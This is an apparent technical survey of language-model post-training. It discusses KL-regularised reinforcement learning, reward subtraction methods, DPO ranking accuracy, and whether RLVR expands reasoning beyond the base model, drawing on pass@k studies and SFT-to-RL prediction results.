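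The fall in this example is modest and temporary, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model needs at most 6 samples on average to produce an optimal response, and training makes this number grow exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. Training then takes exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty has to be weak for the model to reach a high reward, but a weak penalty also lets the model move away from the best response.

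Their remedy is to penalise departure from the most recent policy and update this reference from time to time. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(k r(x,y)/β)

which is the optimum for a single round with β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 reduce B to 0.12, and 14 rounds raise the rare response above 50%. The weight of the starting reward can therefore shrink towards zero while the penalty in each round stays strong. Even so, C remains 1.5 times as likely as A after any number of rounds. For a simplified class of models, Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the starting model's coverage controls the total number of samples and gradient steps these methods need. That still leaves about a million samples for the rare response.

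*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) goes further and uses the policy that generated each response as the reference. In large training systems, this is often a slightly older copy of the model. The odds formula still holds, but the starting reward is now that of the older copy.

### Exchanging one reward for another

When developers know the reward for which a model is optimal, they can subtract it. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, start from a baseline model π_BL that someone has already trained on a baseline reward r_BL, and want good responses for a target reward r. If the two optimal policies have the same SFT model as a reference and the same β, dividing one closed-form solution by the other gives

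π_r(y|x) ∝ π_BL(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − r_BL(x,y))/β)

The teacher in the earlier example was trained on a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, with C highest because raters liked long answers. It wrote A, B and C about 17%, 15% and 68% of the time. Suppose the target reward is instead 1 for A and C and 0 for B. At β = 1, the formula gives 29%, 27% and 44%, the same as training the SFT model directly on correctness. Further KL-regularised training with the teacher as the reference would add the new reward to the old one, giving about 18%, 6% and 75% and keeping the raters' preference for long answers. The formula subtracts only r_BL, so the SFT model's own starting reward remains.

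Chakraborty and colleagues use this to choose tokens during generation, without changing any model's parameters. Their method builds on *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies a frozen model's probability for each token by exp(λV). V is the average reward if the frozen model writes the rest of the response after that token, and λ sets how strongly V affects the probabilities.

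The average can be misleading. Suppose half of the frozen model's continuations after "is" earn 1 and half earn 0, while every continuation after "was" earns 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.6, which favours "was". But a model trained on this reward with β = 0.1 would nearly always choose a continuation that earns 1 after "is", which makes "is" worth almost 1.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore let the baseline model finish the response. At each position they take ten candidate tokens, complete the response after each one, score the completions with the target reward and favour tokens with high scores. If the baseline reward differs from the target, they also multiply each score by π_r/π_BL for the completion to correct for the difference. By the formula above, this ratio is proportional to exp((r − r_BL)/β). If the baseline model rarely produces responses with high target reward, a few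 completions get enormous weights and most contribute little, so poor coverage is a problem here too. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a 500-token response requires about 5,000 completions, or roughly 1.25 million tokens.

Their theorem covers the case where the baseline and target rewards are the same. The average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

β KL(π*‖π_SFT) − αh

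where π* is a policy with the highest expected reward, α is the strength of a second KL penalty applied to each token, and h is never negative. If the SFT model gives the best responses a total probability of p, the smallest possible value of this KL divergence is log(1/p). The first term is therefore at least 0.69β for the A/B/C prompt and 13.8β for the rare response. The theorem has no term for the difference between two rewards, so the evidence for the other case comes from experiments. In those, the version with the correction earned a higher average target reward than the version without it.

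### Steering a large model with two small ones

Subtraction also works when nobody has written the reward down. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) uses the log-ratio of a small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning, log(π_tuned/π_untuned), as a reward for a much larger model. The tuned model's log-probabilities include the small model's starting reward. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities removes that starting reward and leaves what fine-tuning added. The large model then contributes its own starting reward, which is presumably better.

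Suppose a small model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, where B is the wrong answer, and training on correctness at β = 1 changes them to 0.29, 0.27 and 0.44. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.46 for A and C and 0.54 for B. If a large model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, multiplying by these ratios and rescaling gives 0.37, 0.14 and 0.49. This lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.14 without training the large model.

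Zhou and colleagues approximate this with a search. The large model writes several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, the two small models score them, and the search continues from the best few. Scoring an unfinished response makes sense because the intermediate values cancel. If the tuned model is optimal for a reward given at the end, β times the log-ratio so far equals the value of the current text minus the value of the prompt. However, these values are calculated as if the tuned small model will write the rest of the response, when the large model actually writes it.

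On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models themselves won only about 10% of the time. A reward learned by a weak model can therefore improve a stronger one, but the search can only choose among continuations that the large model samples.

### Bounds based on the gap between rewards

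For two rewards r_1 and r_2, let D be the largest value of r_1 − r_2 over all responses to a prompt, minus the smallest. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change D. If π_1 and π_2 are the optimal policies for the two rewards, with the same β and reference model, then

exp(−D/β) ≤ π_1(y|x)/π_2(y|x) ≤ exp(D/β)

for every response. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove a bound of this type. It also limits the cost of training on the wrong reward. Using π_2 when r_1 is the reward we want lowers the KL-regularised objective by β KL(π_2‖π_1), which is at most D.

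These bounds don't separate the easy case from the hard one. Under Assumption 1, the starting reward is constant, so D is 1 for both the A/B/C prompt and the prompt with the rare good response. The second prompt is harder because its good response starts with a low probability, which D doesn't include.

Huang, Li and colleagues want to save on human feedback by using existing reward models, including rewards computed from other language models. Their main result bounds coverage by a policy's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective, which suggests collecting data with whichever policy scores highest. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove

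E[π*(y|x)/π(y|x)] ≤ 1 + κ · (shortfall of π)/β, with y drawn from π*

where π* is the optimal policy and κ is roughly exp(2R/β) when β is small. For the starting model in the A/B/C example, the bound is 2.1 at β = 1, and the true value is 1.2. At β = 0.1 the true value is 2.0, but the bound is about two billion. The result is therefore informative only when the KL penalty is fairly strong.

### What the argument by Wang and colleagues needs

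If exact matching replaces total variation, Wang and colleagues' derivation of the SFT loss works for any starting reward. It requires only that the reference model give every response a positive probability.

The advice to use a smaller learning rate for SFT depends on how well the starting reward matches the task reward. The smaller rate is meant to preserve the base model's properties, but staying close to that model helps only where the two rewards match. They may match on grammar and facts but differ on whether to answer a question or continue it with more questions. A smaller learning rate slows changes in both areas, including those the task requires.

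The logits predict how well a text will do at the task only to the extent that the starting reward and the task reward rank texts alike.

Wang and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.01, so a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, should multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by e^100. In theory, this overwhelms almost any starting preference. But the DPO loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so training can achieve the whole change by making the rejected response less likely, without making the chosen one more likely. The loss also doesn't directly constrain responses missing from the preference data.

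Coverage gives a more precise meaning to Wang and colleagues' idea that SFT brings the implicit reward into a reasonable range. If demonstrations raise the probability of the good response from one in a million to one in ten, it takes about ten samples on average to get one, and a β of about 0.15 is enough to raise that probability to 99%. The starting reward after SFT can still be highest for a wrong answer.

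## Experiments on models whose starting reward does not fit the task

Training experiments can measure how badly a model's starting reward fits a task and how much of that reward is left after training. Every language model is soft-optimal for some reward, so these experiments can't test whether a particular model is.

### A smaller learning rate for SFT

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on UltraChat-200K. They then trained each on the UltraFeedback preference data with DPO or with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. They cut the learning rate for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage from the usual 0.00002 to a quarter of that for Llama and a twentieth for Mistral, and kept the settings of the later stage unchanged. The table shows win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, controlled for length because model judges tend to pick longer answers.

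| Training | Llama, usual rate | Llama, smaller rate | Mistral, usual rate | Mistral, smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 21.5 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 23.5 | 28.5 | 24.1 | about 30 |

Wang and colleagues had predicted a gain from the smaller learning rate, reasoning that SFT lacks a working KL term and smaller steps can replace it. But the same gain would be expected if the usual rate were too high for these models. A high rate can make a model forget useful things from pretraining or fit the examples too closely, neither of which involves rewards. The smaller rate also improved the SFT models themselves a little. The baselines were public checkpoints from the team that developed SimPO, so the two sets of models may differ in more than the learning rate.

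A better test would compare SFT models that are equally far from the base model in KL divergence but were trained at different learning rates. If only the distance matters, they should do equally well after DPO. The smaller rate also did not always help. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it lowered Mistral's score after SimPO from 22.6 to 14.9.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the SFT loss with the losses they derived from the Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger divergences. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were lower after SFT but higher after DPO, by 0.2 to 0.7 points for Llama and 1.6 to 2.1 for Mistral. They regard this as support for the KL term. But the losses they list omit the value of the prompt, so they are not the ones the theory implies. The smallest gains may also be noise, because with 805 prompts a score near 20% has a standard error of roughly one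 point.

### How SFT and DPO affect each other

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on SFT checkpoints, performance after DPO levelled off once SFT had run for about 150 steps. At 128 examples per step, the model had seen about 19,000 conversations by then, or a tenth of the dataset. One would expect fast early progress even without a theory of implicit rewards, because a base model that has just learned to answer a question and stop is a much better starting point for DPO than one that hasn't.

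Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward matched people's preferences during SFT, by computing the DPO loss on annotated pairs of responses from AlpacaEval 2. Lower loss, meaning a closer match, was associated with higher scores on the benchmark. This result is informative because the implicit reward could have been unrelated to performance. But the pairs and the scores come from the same benchmark, and almost any two measures that improve during training will be correlated across checkpoints.

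They then split both datasets into four parts and alternated between SFT and DPO:

| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

These are again length-controlled win rates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. We would expect the falls under exact matching, because its solution doesn't depend on the starting model. Each SFT stage pulls the model back towards the UltraChat answers, and a model that imitates those answers scores about 5. We would also expect the falls if we thought of SFT as plain imitation. Neither view explains why the win rate didn't recover in the last DPO stage.

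### Rankings that preference training leaves in place

Preference data give a more direct measure of how well a starting reward fits. If raters prefer one response but the model gives the other a higher probability, the starting reward ranks that pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of pairs that more than a dozen open models rank correctly. On the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot answers compared by raters, every model scored between 45% and 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

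Much of this is because log-probabilities favor shorter responses, while raters tend to prefer longer ones. When Chen and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead, the scores on HH-RLHF rose to between 49% and 53%. The fit also varies a lot with the data. On one synthetic dataset, even the unadjusted scores were between 66% and 80%.

Preference training hardly changed these numbers. On Alpaca Farm, a dataset with several human votes for each pair, the SFT version of Zephyr-7B ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly and the DPO version 42.1%. For Tulu 2, the figures were 41.9% and 42.1%. Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and tracked a sample of the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start.

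The odds formula shows how much the log-odds must change to reverse a ranking. Suppose the preferred response is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the extra tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5. If the responses are otherwise equally likely, the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one start at −20. If 75% of raters prefer it, the Bradley–Terry model puts its reward 1.1 higher. The optimal policy adds 1.1/β to the log-odds. When β = 0.1, this adds 11, which is too little to reverse the ranking. When β = 0.01, it adds 110, which is more than enough.

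Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate how accurately several tuned models would rank the Alpaca Farm pairs if training had reached the optimum. They tried five values of β between 0.01 and 10, and the median result for Zephyr and Tulu 2 was 99%. This suggests that wrong rankings usually persist because training stops long before the optimum, not because of the objective.

They also prove that if the preferred response starts c behind in log-odds, the DPO loss on the pair must fall to −log σ(βc) before the model ranks the pair correctly. For c = 20 and β = 0.1, this is 0.13, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. At a loss of 0.3, the implicit reward is already higher for the preferred response, but the log-odds have moved by only 10.5 of the 20 needed. For c = 50, the loss must fall to 0.007. Because the implicit reward leaves out the starting reward, it can rank a pair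 correctly when the model's probabilities don't.

These results measure a mismatch and show that it persists. They don't depend on interpreting the starting model as optimal, since π_ref appears in the DPO loss anyway. By themselves, they are also weak evidence of how well a model writes, because it may be very unlikely to write either response in a pair. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rates and found that the two rose together while the model stayed close to its starting point. When the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The same happened when they reduced the weight of the reference model in the loss, so removing the starting reward can improve the rankings while making the writing worse.

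DPO can also change a model where no change is needed. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any DPO-type loss that moves the model closer to the ideal on the poor prompts must move it away from the ideal on the others. Suppose raters prefer A to B three to one, and the model already writes them in that proportion. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds, giving nine to one. DPO in effect counts the same preference twice, once in the starting reward and once in the data. This is harmful if the model should reflect the spread of human preferences, as Hu and colleagues want, but someone who only wants the most popular answer would welcome the change.

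Starting preferences can also survive simply because the task reward doesn't penalise them. In the A/B/C example, training on correctness left the odds between the two correct responses unchanged. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked what happened during DPO and reinforcement learning to unintended habits that the Tülu 3 models had picked up from their SFT data. The habits grew stronger or weaker in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but they generally didn't disappear. The odds formula explains why such habits survive, but not why their strength changes unpredictably.

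### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group of entirely wrong answers provides no training signal.

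Researchers disagree about whether such training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the model's expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

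| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model did much better with a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal with other models and benchmarks, including programming and problems with images. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. They conclude that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce but doesn't give it new ones. A model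 trained on solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

A softmax gives every response some probability, so "could already produce" has to mean within a realistic number of samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution if sampled an astronomical number of times.

The odds formula rules out the pull of the starting reward as an explanation for the fall in pass@256. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is greater than 1, so on any training problem its pass@k at temperature 1 is at least as high as the starting model's for every k. Yue and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs, so the optimal policy would always be correct. Yet pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The fall must come from how training works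 and not from the objective, unless it is an effect of their sampling settings, which included a temperature of 0.6.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. It then has a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 256 samples, but only an 8% chance in a training group of eight. Most groups for this problem therefore provide no training signal, while updates from other problems still change the model. If those updates reduce the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems like this one, which the base model can solve but rarely does. In the paper's simplified model of training, the policy can converge on a wrong approach before it ever samples the right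 one.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used much larger samples to compare results on individual problems. It tested ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with an unusually long period of reinforcement learning, against the model it started from, with up to 8,192 samples for each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. Both models solved 2,388 problems. The trained model solved 48 that the original did not, and the original solved 175 that the trained model did not. Two sets of samples from the same model would also differ by chance, but the gains and losses would be about equal in number.

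The effect of training depended on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the original, and both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the original 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original 40%. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The losses were also small for larger models. The two models with 14 billion parameters each lost 23 problems that they could solve before training, and gained 8 and 16 new ones.

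Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). The demonstrations used in SFT can contain solutions that the model would almost never sample itself.

### Replies and later results

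The main reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

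Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They took the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. For AIME, they found one for 5 out of 6. These samples are small, and GSM8K consists of school problems. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, since a program rarely passes all its tests by chance. But Wen and colleagues cite another group's model that kept its lead over its base model on recent programming problems. Luck probably explains part of the base models' success on competition mathematics, but it can't explain all of the results.

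Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, a the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the same probability for unsound reasoning. The average training signal, after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ, is

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

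unsound reasoning: −p(a − b)/σ

If a is greater than b, training reinforces sound reasoning on average. The theorem assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never gets right in training, which are the ones the dispute is about. It also groups all sound solutions together, so a rare one could still disappear while sound solutions become more common overall.

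Several papers from 2026 narrow the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made a noticeable fraction of them solvable, but as it continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers had been wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results contradict the strongest version of the claim by Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning adds no newly solvable problems. Training could still be amplifying rare solutions, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

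*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to guide the model on problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside the network and concluded that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

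Yue and colleagues expect that more reinforcement learning of the current kind won't help a model that gives correct answers very little probability, and that the model needs a teacher or a better way of exploring. Their critics expect progress if training goes on long enough, or if the model learns something on easier problems that it can use on harder ones. The odds formula leaves out this second possibility because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can combine skills in new ways, but only if the model already has the individual skills.

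*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answer. According to the survey, the current consensus is that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. I think the evidence supports this view. The proof rarely applies in practice, because a language model's probability of generating a correct answer is never exactly zero.

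### Whether a better SFT score predicts a better final result

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score, which can be a mistake. For example, one model might solve half the problems every time and never solve the others, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the second has a pass@64 of almost 100%, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reinforce on every problem.

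Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL, using hundreds of models. They varied the SFT stage, trained the resulting models with GRPO and measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

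They then compared three predictors: pass@1 after SFT, pass@64 after SFT, and the SFT model's loss on held-out examples. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, where 1 means a perfect ordering. In the first two columns, the SFT models differed in the number of examples and passes through the data. In the last two, they differed in which examples the researchers selected.

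| Predictor | Llama, amount of training varied | Mistral, amount of training varied | Llama, examples varied | Mistral, examples varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not applicable | not applicable |

The SFT score is somewhat useful, but pass@64 is clearly better. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model reliably find solutions it previously found only occasionally. Kang and colleagues didn't use held-out loss to compare different selections of examples, because the loss would also reflect how much the selections differ.

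With two kinds of SFT, a higher score after SFT did not reliably mean a better result after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same examples kept improving Mistral's SFT score for up to four passes, but the result after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score quickly but led to worse final results than training on a random selection. For Qwen3-4B, SFT raised the score well above the base model's, but more passes through the data made the final result worse.

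Models that score higher after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can end up worse after reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming and started GRPO from several checkpoints. The checkpoint with the highest SFT score, after 5.8 passes through the data, was the worst starting point in all three repetitions. Its best pass@10 during GRPO was 0.481, compared with 0.806 for the checkpoint after a single pass. Across checkpoints, higher SFT scores correlated with worse final results (rank correlation −0.75), and higher entropy before GRPO correlated with better ones (+0.69). Further SFT had concentrated the model's probability on fewer responses, so the responses sooner stopped differing in ways that GRPO could use.

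Less SFT isn't always better, though. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the SFT data. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints eventually collapsed, although the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass one.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO, but every kind of SFT tested gave a better final result than GRPO alone. Even eight corrupted examples, which taught the form of a solution without valid reasoning, were enough to reach 69.3%. In that experiment, SFT only had to make the model write in a form in which reinforcement learning could find and reward correct answers, even if the starting reward didn't favour them.
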